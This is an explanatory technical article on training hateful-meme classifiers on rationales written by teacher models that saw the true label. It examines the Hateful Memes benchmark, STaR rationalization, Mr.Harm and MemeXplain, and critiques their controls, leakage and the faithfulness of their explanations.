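# Training hateful-meme classifiers on explanations written with the label in view

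## Hateful memes, written reasons and a teacher that sees the label

Researchers who build abuse detectors use "meme" to mean a picture with a short text laid over it that people share on social media. Most memes are jokes. A hateful meme attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Platforms carry too many memes for human moderators to check each one, so researchers train classifiers to detect the hateful ones.

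Since 2023, several research groups have trained hateful-meme classifiers in two steps. They give a large model, the teacher, a meme with its true label and ask it to explain the label. They then fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on these explanations, called rationales. The student has to classify new memes without the label, so it is unclear whether it has learned to interpret memes or to write like a model that has already seen the label.

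Hateful memes are hard to classify because a harmless caption and a harmless image can be hateful together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an example that is mean rather than hateful. The caption "love the way you smell today" is a compliment over a photograph of roses and an insult over a photograph of a skunk. A classifier that sees only the text cannot distinguish these two memes, and one that sees only the image cannot distinguish the insult from the same skunk photograph with a harmless remark about how skunks smell. Classifying real memes often also requires outside knowledge, such as who is in the photograph.

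### The Hateful Memes benchmark

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built the Hateful Memes dataset so that a classifier would have to combine picture and text. They define hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, nationality, religion, sex, sexual orientation and disability. Attacks include violent or dehumanizing speech, statements of inferiority and calls for exclusion. Attacks on terrorist groups do not count, and attacks on famous individuals count only if they target one of the listed characteristics.

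The dataset started from more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. After filtering, trained annotators rebuilt the remaining memes with licensed stock photographs, and other annotators rated how hateful the rebuilt memes were. For each hateful meme, the annotators then looked for "benign confounders", which are minimal replacements of the picture or the text that make the meme harmless. These confounders make up 40% of the original development and test sets. Another 40% are memes that are hateful only when the picture and text are combined, 10% are hateful through the text or the picture alone, and 10% are random harmless memes.

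The design made the benchmark hard for the models of 2020. On the original test set, a text-only classifier reached 62.8% accuracy, image-only classifiers about 52%, and the best combined model 69.5%. A new group of trained annotators reached 84.7%, with each of ten batches between 83% and 87%. This is the benchmark's published human accuracy, and it measures agreement with the official labels. Trained people disagreed with those labels about 15% of the time, so a teacher that explains the official label will sometimes justify a label that a careful person would reject.

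The dataset comes in five files. According to its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the "seen" files belong to the original paper and the "unseen" files to a competition held later in 2020. The counts of hateful memes below come from *Findings of the WOAH 5 Shared Task* (Mathias, Nie and colleagues, 2021), which added finer labels for the group attacked and the type of attack.

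| Split | Memes | Of which hateful |
|---|---|---|
| train | 8,500 | 3,007 |
| dev seen | 500 | 246 |
| test seen | 1,000 | 480 |
| dev unseen | 540 | 199 |
| test unseen | 2,000 | not given |

The rows add up to more than the roughly 12,000 distinct memes. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) explains that dev unseen mostly repeats memes from dev seen and adds only 140 new ones.

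Papers test on different files, so their scores cannot be ranked against each other. Mathias and colleagues evaluate on test seen. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) evaluates its system, MemeReason, on the 2,000 memes of test unseen. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Beneath the Surface*, seem to have used a third test set. All the accuracies they report on this benchmark for their system, Mr.Harm, and its variants are multiples of 0.2 points, the step size of a 500-meme test. Yet Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, print scores from many papers in one table with no column for the split.

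Accuracy depends on which file is used, because the mix of labels differs. A classifier that always answers "not hateful" scores about 51% on dev seen and 63% on dev unseen. The winning competition entry's score of 0.8450, reported by Meta (formerly Facebook), is not directly comparable with the human score of 84.7%. The winning score is an AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, while the human score is an accuracy from a different test set.

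### From output probabilities to written reasons

Training a small model to imitate a large one is called knowledge distillation. In the version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, made standard, the small model imitates the large one's output probabilities. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of showing a garbage truck and a far tinier one of showing a carrot. Those ratios tell the student which things resemble each other, and a bare label does not. To make such small numbers count in training, Hinton and colleagues soften the probabilities:

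q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the network's raw score for class i, and T is a "temperature". Raising T above its usual value of 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's softened outputs, its errors fell to 74.

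This method provides little information in hateful meme detection. The task has only two classes, so each meme has one wrong answer and there is no ratio among wrong answers to learn from. The teacher's output for a meme reduces to one number, which can show how unsure the teacher is but not what is wrong with the meme.

A written rationale can. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, prompted PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, with a few worked examples and had it write a rationale and a label for each new input. They then trained much smaller models on two tasks at once, predicting the label and reproducing the rationale, with the combined loss

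L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

where λ sets the weight of the rationale task. The student does not need a rationale in order to predict a label, so the large model can stay behind after training. On e-SNLI, a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, a student that trained this way on 12.5% of the data beat ordinary fine-tuning on all of it.

PaLM wrote its rationales without seeing the human labels, so the rationales can contradict them. When the teacher misjudges an example, the student can learn the right label alongside an argument for the wrong one.

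### One meme, two rationales

Take an invented meme. The picture shows a small car parked across two bays, and the caption reads "My wife's parking is really coming along." A teacher that has to explain the label "hateful" might write:

> The badly parked car turns the caption's praise into mockery, and the joke depends on the stereotype that women cannot drive.

For the label "not hateful" the same teacher might write:

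> The caption teases one driver about one piece of parking. The tone is affectionate, and it makes no claim about women in general.

Both are fluent, and both point to things that really are in the meme. Call the meme x, the label y and the rationale r. A teacher that sees the label draws its rationale from P(r | x, y), the distribution of rationales given the meme and the label. An answer-blind teacher draws from P(r | x). For an idealised teacher the laws of probability tie the two together:

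P(r | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · P(r | x, y)

If the teacher leans 70 to 30 towards "not hateful", about seven in ten of its answer-blind rationales will be of the harmless kind. Once it sees the label "hateful", all of them will be of the other kind. Bayes' rule adds a detail that matters later:

P(r | x, y) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r) / P(y | x)

Showing the teacher the label reweights each rationale in proportion to P(y | x, r), which is how strongly the rationale points to that label. The teacher therefore favours rationales that make the label most obvious. Real language models follow these equations only roughly, but the direction of the effect is clear.

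The student has to write from x alone. If it trains on label-conditioned rationales, then with enough data it will produce rationales for "hateful" and "not hateful" in the proportions of the dataset's labels instead of the teacher's own predictions. The recipe's main attraction is that the labels correct the teacher in this way. Conditioning on the label also creates a mismatch between training and use, because the teacher is given the label before it starts writing, whereas the student has to predict it, explicitly or implicitly, to start the right kind of rationale.

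### How the answer got into the prompt

Training on rationales that a model wrote with the answer in view goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In this method, a model writes a rationale and then an answer for every problem in a training set. The researchers keep the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tune the original model on them and repeat. The loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

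For those failed problems, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and asked the model for a rationale that leads to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, so that the model appeared to have written the rationale without help. They called this "rationalization" and described it as sampling from P(r | x, y) instead of P(r | x).

Rationalization helped more on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, than on grade-school mathematics problems. On CommonsenseQA, the model reached 60.0% accuracy when it trained on answers alone, 68.8% with the self-teaching loop and 72.5% with rationalization added. On the mathematics problems, rationalization raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

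Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that many of the hinted rationales followed roughly the same pattern: the answer must have a certain property, this option has it, so this option is the answer. They thought this was closer to filling in a template than to reasoning. They also warned that tasks with a high chance of a lucky guess, such as binary decisions, yield many poor rationales, and they called filtering out bad reasoning in such tasks an open problem. The warning applies to hateful meme detection because it is a binary decision.

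STaR showed the model the correct answer only where it had failed, but later work did so routinely. *Beyond Answers* (2024), which distills several teachers into one small model, puts the correct answer in the teacher's prompt from the start to keep the rationales valid. Lin and colleagues had already done the same for memes in 2023, giving their teacher, ChatGPT, the meme's text, a machine-written caption of its picture and the true label. They argue that the label reduces hallucination and filters out invalid rationales. It does keep out arguments for the wrong verdict, but the teacher can still give bad arguments for the right one.

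The practical case for showing the label is still strong. The 8,500 training memes in Hateful Memes already have labels, while written human reasons are slow and expensive to collect and can be poor. Zelikman and colleagues found one irrelevant sentence about rivers and valleys more than 400 times in a crowdsourced set of explanations for CommonsenseQA.

Teacher models often misjudge memes when they can't see the label. In Lin and colleagues' test, ChatGPT, prompted directly, classified 60.0% of Hateful Memes correctly. Xu and colleagues measured 63.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that accepts images. At that level, almost four in ten rationales written without the label would support the wrong one. Discarding them would remove the hardest memes from the training set but keep rationales that reached the right label by luck.

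Both of those models are weak by current standards, and ChatGPT had no access to the pictures. Prompted systems built on larger open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, score between 65.6% and 75.8% in Xu and colleagues' table. The table leaves out closed models such as OpenAI's because their safety filters may block very harmful memes. The case for showing the label probably weakens as teachers improve, but the size of that effect cannot be estimated from these figures.

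### HatReD: people explaining a label they already know

The main collection of human-written reasons is HatReD. *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023) describes it as the first hateful meme dataset with written explanations. HatReD has 3,304 reasons for 3,228 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, all labelled "hateful". Some memes have more than one reason because they attack more than one group. The training set has 2,982 memes and the test set has 246, the same as the number of hateful memes in the dev seen split of Hateful Memes.

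Four native English speakers wrote the reasons, without having to decide whether a meme was hateful. Each saw the meme, the characteristic under attack (such as religion), the type of attack (such as contempt) and the names of people or places that an image search had recognised in the picture. The names mattered because some memes make sense only to a viewer who can identify, say, Anne Frank. The annotators then wrote one sentence in a fixed pattern: a verb such as "mocks" or "dehumanizes", the group, and the hateful implication.

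The annotators rated one another's reasons for 1,200 of the memes, and relevance averaged 4.81 out of 5. They had the same training and had discussed earlier rounds together. A later evaluation on the test memes mixed human and machine reasons in scrambled order. The human reasons averaged 4.35 for relevance, and the best machine-written ones averaged 3.11.

These human reasons are fully conditioned on the label, as in P(r | x, y), and most of them are good. Knowing the label therefore does not by itself make an explanation false, even if showing a teacher the answer can do measurable harm in training. A historian who explains why a treaty failed also knows the outcome in advance, and may still be right about the causes. But Hee and colleagues describe their data as material for explaining a meme after something else has flagged it, and they advise caution about using it to train detectors.

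### Contamination, leakage and rationalization

Critics of label-conditioned rationales may be referring to any of three problems. *Contamination* occurs when the true labels of test memes reach the classifier, which makes its test score worthless. *Text leakage* occurs when a reader could recover the label from the rationale's wording without seeing the meme. *Post-hoc rationalization* occurs when the writer starts with the conclusion and builds a justification to fit it.

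The parking meme shows that a rationale can have any of these problems without the other two.

- **Contamination only.** The meme is in the test set. An answer-blind teacher writes that a car stands across two bays and that the caption mentions a wife. A faulty script then pastes the true label into the classifier's input beside this text. The description gives nothing away and justifies nothing, but the test is void.
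- **Text leakage only.** The meme is in the training set with the label "hateful". An answer-blind teacher weighs the picture and the caption, concludes that the meme mocks women as bad drivers, and writes that down. Anyone can read the label off the sentence, yet no test label has gone anywhere and the reasoning came before the verdict.
- **Post-hoc rationalization only.** The teacher sees the label "hateful" on the same training meme and writes that the caption draws on an old joke about wives and cars, with the picture as the punchline. The sentence would fit either label, so it leaks almost nothing, but the teacher wrote it to support a verdict it already had.

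The standard recipe can be used without contamination. Lin and colleagues, for example, show the teacher labels only for training memes and give the student each test meme without a rationale from the teacher. Text leakage is harder to judge. Every HatReD reason fully reveals the label through words such as "mocks" and "dehumanizes", but a reason that hid what is wrong with a meme would be useless to a moderator. Formal scores can measure how much a rationale reveals about the label, but a high score is a problem only if the student learns the revealing phrases instead of the features of memes that justify them.

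A post-hoc rationalization can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful. Zelikman and colleagues adopt Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. A HatReD reason can be true of the meme and plausible, but it is not faithful to any classifier, because it does not describe a classifier's reasoning. A student that learns to write such reasons may produce equally convincing text while basing its verdict on a single word in the caption. Zelikman and colleagues raise the possibility that their own system might settle on an answer at once and then write a rationale to justify it.

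Readers' ratings cannot rule that out. Crowdworkers in the STaR study ranked the model's rationales above human-written ones, but Zelikman and colleagues declined to conclude that the model explained as well as a person. Such rankings measure plausibility, while evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model's behaviour, such as whether its verdict changes when someone changes the rationale.

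## Mr.Harm (2023): a language model explains the label and a small model learns from it

Mr.Harm is an early and fairly simple version of this approach, and later papers still list it as a baseline. Lin and colleagues published it in December 2023 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on language processing. Its models are old and its scores are out of date, but its design still matters because it separates learning to explain a meme from learning to classify it.

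### From meme to rationale

The teacher is gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It accepted only text, so Mr.Harm gives it a machine-written caption of the image, the meme's words and the true label. Mr.Harm then prompts it for a short rationale that leads to the label "without explicitly indicating the label", though the rationale may still reveal it.

Lin and colleagues call this step abductive reasoning, which usually means finding the best explanation for a known fact. Here an annotator's judgment takes the place of the known fact, and the teacher model is never required to compare it with the opposite judgment.

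The caption also limits the information the teacher gets about the image. For the parking meme, a captioning model might write "a small car in a car park" and leave out the detail that makes the joke work, which is that the car stands across two bays. A teacher that has to explain the label "harmful" could still guess correctly that the praise is sarcastic, because the label makes that reading likely, but the guess would not be based on the picture.

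The student learns from the teacher's rationales but receives more information about the picture than the teacher did. It is a T5, a small language model that turns one text into another, and Lin and colleagues feed it image features along with the meme's text.

### Two losses, one after the other

Call the image I, the meme's text T, the rationale r and the label y. In stage one, the student learns to write the teacher's rationale word by word:

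L₁ = −Σ_t log p_θ(r_t | r_<t, I, T)

Here r_t is the next token (a word or part of one), r_<t is everything before it, and θ is the student's weights. The student's input does not include the true label, although the label shaped every rationale the student imitates.

In stage two, training continues from the same weights with a new target, the label alone:

L₂ = −log p_θ(y | I, T)

Because the two tasks follow one another, Mr.Harm needs no weight like Hsieh and colleagues' λ to balance them.

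At test time, the student outputs only the label, so the rationales can influence that label only through the changes that stage one made to the weights. A bad explanation of its own therefore cannot lead it to a wrong label, but a moderator who uses it gets no reasons for its decision.

### What the rationales added

Two of the three test sets are new to this report: Harm-C, which contains memes about COVID-19, and Harm-P, which contains memes about US politics. *MOMENTA* (Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) defines a harmful meme as one that could harm an individual, an organization, a community or society, for example through defamation or emotional distress. This is broader than hate speech, because a meme that unfairly damages a politician's reputation can count as harmful without attacking anyone's race or religion. The annotators agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of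 0.683 on Harm-C and 0.675 on Harm-P, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They graded harmful memes as "very" or "partially" harmful, and Mr.Harm merges the two grades.

Lin and colleagues measured what the rationales add by training the same student without stage one. On Hateful Memes, its macro-F1 was 73.41, compared with 75.10 for the full system. *Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents the group's next system, ExplainHM, and reports the same 73.41 for a student without rationales. The table below takes the corresponding figures for Harm-C and Harm-P from that paper. The last column converts the differences in accuracy into numbers of memes.

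| Test set | Memes | Accuracy, full system | Macro-F1, full system | Macro-F1, no rationales | Extra memes classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | 354 | 86.2 | 85.4 | 81.4 | 10 |
| Harm-P | 355 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 5 |
| Hateful Memes | 500 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 9 |

The gains are all in the same direction, but they are small. The accuracy gain on Hateful Memes is 1.8 points, while the standard error for a classifier with 75% accuracy on a random test of 500 memes is about 1.9. Because both versions classified the same memes, a fair test would count how many verdicts changed in each direction. A net gain of nine memes could mean that the rationales fixed nine verdicts and broke none, which would be unlikely by chance, or that they fixed 40 and broke 31, which chance could easily explain. The accuracies also correspond to whole numbers of memes, which suggests single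 training runs, and a second run with a different random seed could shift the result by several memes.

Duplicate memes are a further problem for the Harm-P scores. The code page for *MOMENTA* now marks the first release of Harm-P as obsolete because of them. According to Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, some of the duplicates appeared in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could score well by remembering memes from training.

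The effect on scores may be large. MOMENTA, the detector that Pramanick and colleagues built, has a macro-F1 of 88.3 on Harm-P in the ExplainHM paper, but Breiteneder and colleagues measured an F1 of 59.8 for it on the corrected data. The two papers report similar scores on Harm-C, which did not have the problem (82.8 and 80.8), so a difference in setup probably does not explain the drop on Harm-P. Lin and colleagues do not say which release they used for Mr.Harm, but a score near 90 seems much more likely to come from the first release than from the corrected one.

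### One target instead of two stages

Lin and colleagues also trained two versions in a single stage, with the rationale and the label joined into one target text. On Hateful Memes, macro-F1 fell to 65.77 when the label came first and to 59.29 when the rationale came first. Both versions did far worse than the student that never saw a rationale.

When the label comes first, the student predicts it before writing the explanation, so a poor rationale cannot mislead it. The 7.6-point drop relative to the no-rationale student must therefore have arisen in training. One likely reason is the length of the explanations. ChatGPT's explanations for ExplainHM averaged about 180 words, and a one-word label makes up less than 1% of a target that long. The training loss then mostly depends on how well the student imitates the explanation.

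Putting the rationale before the label lowers performance by another 6.5 points. Train-test mismatch would produce this kind of drop, because the student has to commit to a label as it writes the rationale, and its final prediction then tends to follow what it wrote.

Length cannot be the whole explanation, because single targets containing both the rationale and the answer work elsewhere. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained small language models to answer multiple-choice questions, using rationales from a teacher that had seen the correct answers. On CommonsenseQA, the 2019 model GPT-2 scored 63.1% when trained on answers alone, 67.2% with the rationale before the answer, and 70.9% with the rationale after it. Putting the answer first also worked better for the other two students and on the other two datasets. It was the better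 order in Mr.Harm too, but there neither order beat training on labels alone. Lin and colleagues' two-stage design avoids a problem that was serious for their student but may be mild or absent for others.

### A teacher that could not do the task

Without the label, the teacher was only 60.0% accurate on Hateful Memes, and ChatGPT scored 56.20% in the ExplainHM paper. If the 60.0% figure also holds for the 8,500 training memes, the teacher would have misclassified about 3,400 of them on its own. When given the label, it writes a confident rationale for each of those memes too, supporting a verdict it would not have reached.

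Those rationales may still be true. The label can lead a model to use information that it had but failed to apply, such as a stereotype that the caption only hints at. But the teacher's own verdicts give no reason to trust it on these memes, and the prompt doesn't let it answer that it can't explain why the label is correct.

Lin and colleagues did not test their claim that the label reduces hallucination (invented content). They could have had people count the false statements in rationales written with and without the label. The label adds no detail about the picture, and a teacher model that has to explain the label may guess at details missing from the caption.

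ExplainHM provides some indirect evidence. Its prompt is almost the same as Mr.Harm's, but Lin and colleagues used it twice for each meme, once with "harmless" and once with "harmful", whatever the true label was. The teacher was usually LLaVA, an open model that accepts images, though they also ran a version with ChatGPT. They then gave both rationales to a judge, the same model as the teacher, which chose a verdict.

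If a true label kept the teacher close to the facts, the rationale for the true label should usually have looked better than the rationale for the false one. On Hateful Memes, the LLaVA judge chose correctly 57.0% of the time and the ChatGPT judge 62.0%, against about 50% for guessing. Both judges were already poor at the task, so better judges might have found a clearer difference. Still, a model that can barely distinguish its rationale for the right label from its rationale for the wrong one is unlikely to detect its own fabrications.

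### The Jimmy Carter error

Lin and colleagues published some of their system's mistakes. One involves a harmless meme about Jimmy Carter, the former US president. The student's rationale describes an offence that the meme does not contain, and the classifier labels the meme harmful.

The rationale and the verdict come from different versions of the student, so the rationale can't be taken as the reasoning behind the mistake. Lin and colleagues elicited the rationale after stage one. The verdict comes from the model after stage two, when further training had changed its weights and it produced only labels, without the rationale as input.

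The two outputs may still share a cause. The stage-two model began with the stage-one weights, so it could have kept a tendency to interpret political memes as insults. A politician's name could also trigger both outputs. In the Harm-P training set, 797 of the 1,451 harmful memes with an annotated target attack an individual, typically a well-known one. Pramanick and colleagues weakened this cue by collecting harmless memes with the same search terms, but a small student model could still learn it.

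The training data may also explain the invented offence. The prompt required every rationale for a "harmful" meme to contain something harmful, and the teacher never wrote that a meme looked suspicious at first but turned out to be fine. A student that imitates these rationales learns to follow suspicion with an offence, and will invent one if the meme contains none.

One published error is not enough to decide between these accounts. Researchers could replace Carter's name with an unknown one and check whether the rationale and the verdict both change. They could also count how many memes in the test set get both a false accusation after stage one and a false "harmful" verdict after stage two. If the two coincide no more often than chance, the rationales do not help explain the classifier's mistakes.

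### Three missing controls

Comparing results with and without rationales shows that stage one probably helps a little, but not which property of the rationales is responsible or whether the teacher needed to see the label. Three more versions of stage one, each followed by the same stage two with the true labels, would have helped to answer these questions.

An answer-blind control would have the same teacher explain each training meme without seeing its label. If the student improved just as much, showing the label would be unnecessary. Because the teacher is so weak, label-conditioned rationales would probably work better, but the paper doesn't show by how much. ExplainHM comes closest to this control. Its teacher isn't told which label is true, and its student reached a macro-F1 of 75.39 on Hateful Memes, or 76.39 with ChatGPT as the teacher, against Mr.Harm's 75.10. However, ExplainHM's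 student also reads both rationales as input at test time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the label.

A shuffled-rationale control would scramble the word order of each rationale to test whether the student learns from the argument or only from the vocabulary. Wadhwa and colleagues ran this control on their multiple-choice questions. Shuffling cut GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 67.2% to 34.6% when the rationale came before the answer, but only from 70.9% to 69.6% when it came after. A few key words from each rationale, placed after the answer, worked as well as the full text.

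Mr.Harm resembles the answer-first case because its student also gives a verdict without first writing a rationale. Much of its small gain could therefore come from words such as the name of a group or a stereotype, and little from the reasoning that connects them. This is a guess based on Wadhwa and colleagues' work on a different task, which used only text and a single training stage.

In an experiment with **rationales for wrong labels**, the teacher would defend the opposite of the true label. If these rationales helped the student as much as the original ones, stage one would be teaching background knowledge, such as who is in the picture and what the caption refers to. If they hurt the student, it would matter which label a rationale defends. The experiment would have required little extra work by 2024, because ExplainHM had already generated a rationale for each label of every meme.

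### How the scores aged

Newer systems have caught up with Mr.Harm without using its method. *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (2025) introduces ALARM, which uses no human labels and is built on a model with 72 billion parameters. On a 500-meme version of Hateful Memes, the paper lists ALARM at 75.80% and Mr.Harm at 75.40%, a difference of two memes.

In *SGoT-R1*, Wang, Su and colleagues used only labels to fine-tune Qwen2-VL-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model that accepts images. This label-only model scored 78.6% on Hateful Memes, and their full system, which also trains on simulated users' interpretations, scored 84.5%. Those scores come from a 1,000-meme test and are not comparable with Mr.Harm's. On Harm-C, the two papers' test sets have the same size and mix of labels, and the label-only model scored 85.9%, classifying one fewer meme correctly than Mr.Harm.

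## MemeXplain (2025): GPT-4o explanations as training targets and test references

Mr.Harm gives moderators a label without an explanation. In *MemeIntel*, Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues (2025) wanted a classifier that gives both, so they needed an explanation for every meme in their data. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, write these explanations with the true label in view. They named the resulting dataset MemeXplain. The student model they trained on it is called MemeIntel, like the paper.

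HatReD, by Hee and colleagues, already offered human-written reasons for memes from the same benchmark. Kmainasi and colleagues did not use them because they found the sentences unnatural and thought they neglected the picture. HatReD also covers only hateful memes, so a student model would have no training targets for explaining harmless ones.

### One function for the teacher, one for the student

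Kmainasi and colleagues describe the recipe with two functions:

f(i, l) = e

g(i) = (l, e)

Here i is the meme, l is its label and e is the explanation. GPT-4o computes f once per meme before training, which corresponds to sampling from P(r | x, y). The student learns g, which produces both the label and the explanation from the meme alone.

The prompt for f gives GPT-4o the role of an expert in detecting hateful images and states that a human expert has already classified this one. It includes the instruction "Do not change or re-identify the classified label of the image." GPT-4o then has to describe the picture, paraphrase the text, explain how the two together support the known hateful content, and write up to 100 words on why these elements led the human to that classification. GPT-4o has no record of the annotators' thinking, so its account of their reasons is a guess. The design therefore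 produces post-hoc rationalization, and as with Mr.Harm, the teacher model has no way to flag a label that looks wrong.

The published prompt has a slot for the label, but its later instructions always use the word "hateful". For a harmless meme, the prompt as printed would give the label "not hateful" and then ask why the human found the image hateful. The paper shows no separate prompt for harmless memes, which make up almost two-thirds of the training set. The researchers may have adapted the wording, because GPT-4o's rationale for at least one harmless meme defends the harmless label.

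MemeXplain chose the 100-word limit after trying several lengths. Earlier studies had found that very short rationales often fail to help readers and that raters are reluctant to read long ones. MemeXplain also set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, which makes its output nearly repeatable, and kept one English rationale per meme.

| Dataset | Train | Dev | Test | Average rationale in training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
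| Hateful Memes | 8,500 | 540 | 2,000 | 87 words |
| ArMeme | 4,007 | 584 | 1,134 | 70 words in Arabic, 94 in English |

For Hateful Memes, the dev and test sets are the dev unseen and test unseen files. Of the 2,000 memes in the test file, 750 are hateful, so a classifier that always answers "not hateful" has 62.5% accuracy. ArMeme contains Arabic memes from social media, labeled for propaganda instead of hate. About 66% are "not propaganda" and 24% "propaganda", with the rest "not-meme" or "other". GPT-4o explained each ArMeme label twice, once in Arabic and once in English.

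### What the raters judged

Because the rationales were to serve as the standard for training and testing, Kmainasi and colleagues had people check them. Six native Arabic speakers with fluent English and at least a bachelor's degree did the rating. Three of them scored each rationale on four five-point scales:

- **Informativeness:** whether the rationale gives enough detail to explain the label.
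- **Clarity:** whether the language is easy to understand.
- **Plausibility:** whether the rationale logically supports the label.
- **Faithfulness:** whether it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the label.

Raters scored the whole test set for Hateful Memes and the Arabic ArMeme rationales, and a random 200 of the English ArMeme rationales. Raters later scored a sample of 100 explanations written by the student.

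| Explanations | Faithfulness | Clarity | Plausibility | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Hateful Memes | 4.01 | 4.18 | 4.04 | 4.10 |
| GPT-4o, ArMeme, Arabic | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| GPT-4o, ArMeme, English | 3.91 | 4.50 | 3.81 | 4.13 |
| Student, Hateful Memes | 4.41 | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.54 |

According to their guidelines, the raters saw each meme with its assigned label and an explanation for that label, and did "not have to agree or disagree with the given label." In the parking example, a careful rater could therefore give a 5 for plausibility to the rationale about sexist stereotypes if the label was "hateful", and also to the rationale about affectionate teasing if the label was "not hateful". The scores don't show which label is right, or whether GPT-4o would have reached it without being given it.

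The faithfulness scale has the same limit, because it does not measure faithfulness to a model. The labels came from the dataset's human annotators, and the raters had no information about any model's computation. Under the guidelines, they judge "how well the explanation reflects the logic behind the label", so they have to work out for themselves what that logic might be. A score of 4.01 therefore means the rationale fits the assigned label well. In the GPT-4o rows, faithfulness and plausibility never differ by more than 0.1, as one would expect if raters treated them as nearly the same question.

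Kmainasi and colleagues also report how closely the raters agreed, using the index

r = 1 − S² / σ²

where S² is the variance of the scores for one item and σ² is the largest variance possible, which is 4 on a five-point scale. The average is above 0.92 for Hateful Memes, roughly what three raters get when two give a 4 and the third gives a 5. The index does not correct for chance, so raters who gave every rationale a 4 without reading it would reach a perfect 1.

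The choice of sample seems to matter too. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Kmainasi and colleagues reported ratings for only 200 of the Hateful Memes rationales, with averages from 4.56 to 4.68. The averages fell by about half a point once the raters covered the full test set. The student's higher scores are therefore hard to interpret, because they come from just 100 memes. The student may write better explanations than its teacher, but the sample may also have been easy or the raters lenient. The paper also doesn't report whether those raters saw the true label or the one the student predicted. If they saw the student's, they could have given full marks to a good defence of a wrong label.

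### Labels first, then labels with explanations

Before using any rationales, Kmainasi and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on labels alone. On Hateful Memes, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 77.9% accuracy and Meta's 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached 77.7%. They chose Llama as the student model.

They then trained it with the loss

L = L_label + W · L_explanation

In stage one, W is 0 and the student learns only to classify. In stage two, W is 1 and the student learns to write the label and the explanation together. Mr.Harm's student instead learned rationales first and labels second.

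Kmainasi and colleagues give two reasons for this design. First, classification requires a precise choice between labels and explanation requires fluent prose, so they argue that combining the two losses too early in training produces conflicting gradients, which push the model's weights in different directions. Second, keeping the two tasks entirely separate could cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses one skill while learning another, so stage two keeps the label loss. It also uses a lower learning rate, which makes the changes to the weights smaller at each step. In the February version, the rate is cut twentyfold.

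For comparison, MemeXplain trained a single-stage student on labels with explanations from the start. The table also includes the paper's label-only Llama. The table's ArMeme columns use the English rationales.

| Training of Llama 3.2 | Hateful Memes accuracy | Hateful Memes macro-F1 | ArMeme accuracy | ArMeme macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 56.7 | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| Labels only | 77.7 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 45.2 |
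| Single stage | 75.9 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 25.7 |
| Two stages | 79.9 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 53.6 |

Two-stage training clearly outperformed single-stage training. On ArMeme, the single-stage student was close to useless despite its 68.2% accuracy, since always answering "not propaganda" would give 65.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 20.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Kmainasi and colleagues credit reduced gradient conflict, but they did not measure it. They could have computed both gradients on the same memes and checked how often the two point in opposing directions. Answer length could also explain the improvement, as it could for Mr.Harm's single-stage versions, because the label is only a few tokens of an answer close to 100 words long. Another possible cause is the two-stage student's extra round of training on labels.

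### Did the explanations help detection?

Answering this requires comparing the two-stage student with the label-only one. The comparison is difficult because more than the explanations changed, including the prompt and the amount of training. Kmainasi and colleagues warn against it because the two sets of experiments used different training data, but that difference is the presence of explanations, which is what needs testing.

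With that caution, the two-stage student classified 44 more of the 2,000 test memes correctly than the other student. A chance selection of test memes could easily explain this gap only if the two students gave different labels to more than about 500 memes. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the paper doesn't report how much its own models' results varied across runs.

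The published accuracy and F1 scores also imply that the two-stage student answered "hateful" much more readily than the label-only student, so it missed fewer hateful memes but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. The scores work out to the label-only student catching about 430 of the 750 hateful memes and wrongly flagging about 130 harmless ones, and the two-stage student catching about 610 and wrongly flagging about 260.

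That may be a good trade for a platform that wants to miss less hate, but lowering the threshold could bring about a similar change without any explanations. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would help show whether the model got better at distinguishing hateful memes from harmless ones or just flagged more of them, but the paper doesn't report it. Another useful control would be to continue the label-only training with stage two's learning rate and number of passes through the data. Without these controls, the results don't establish that the rationales helped, though they may have.

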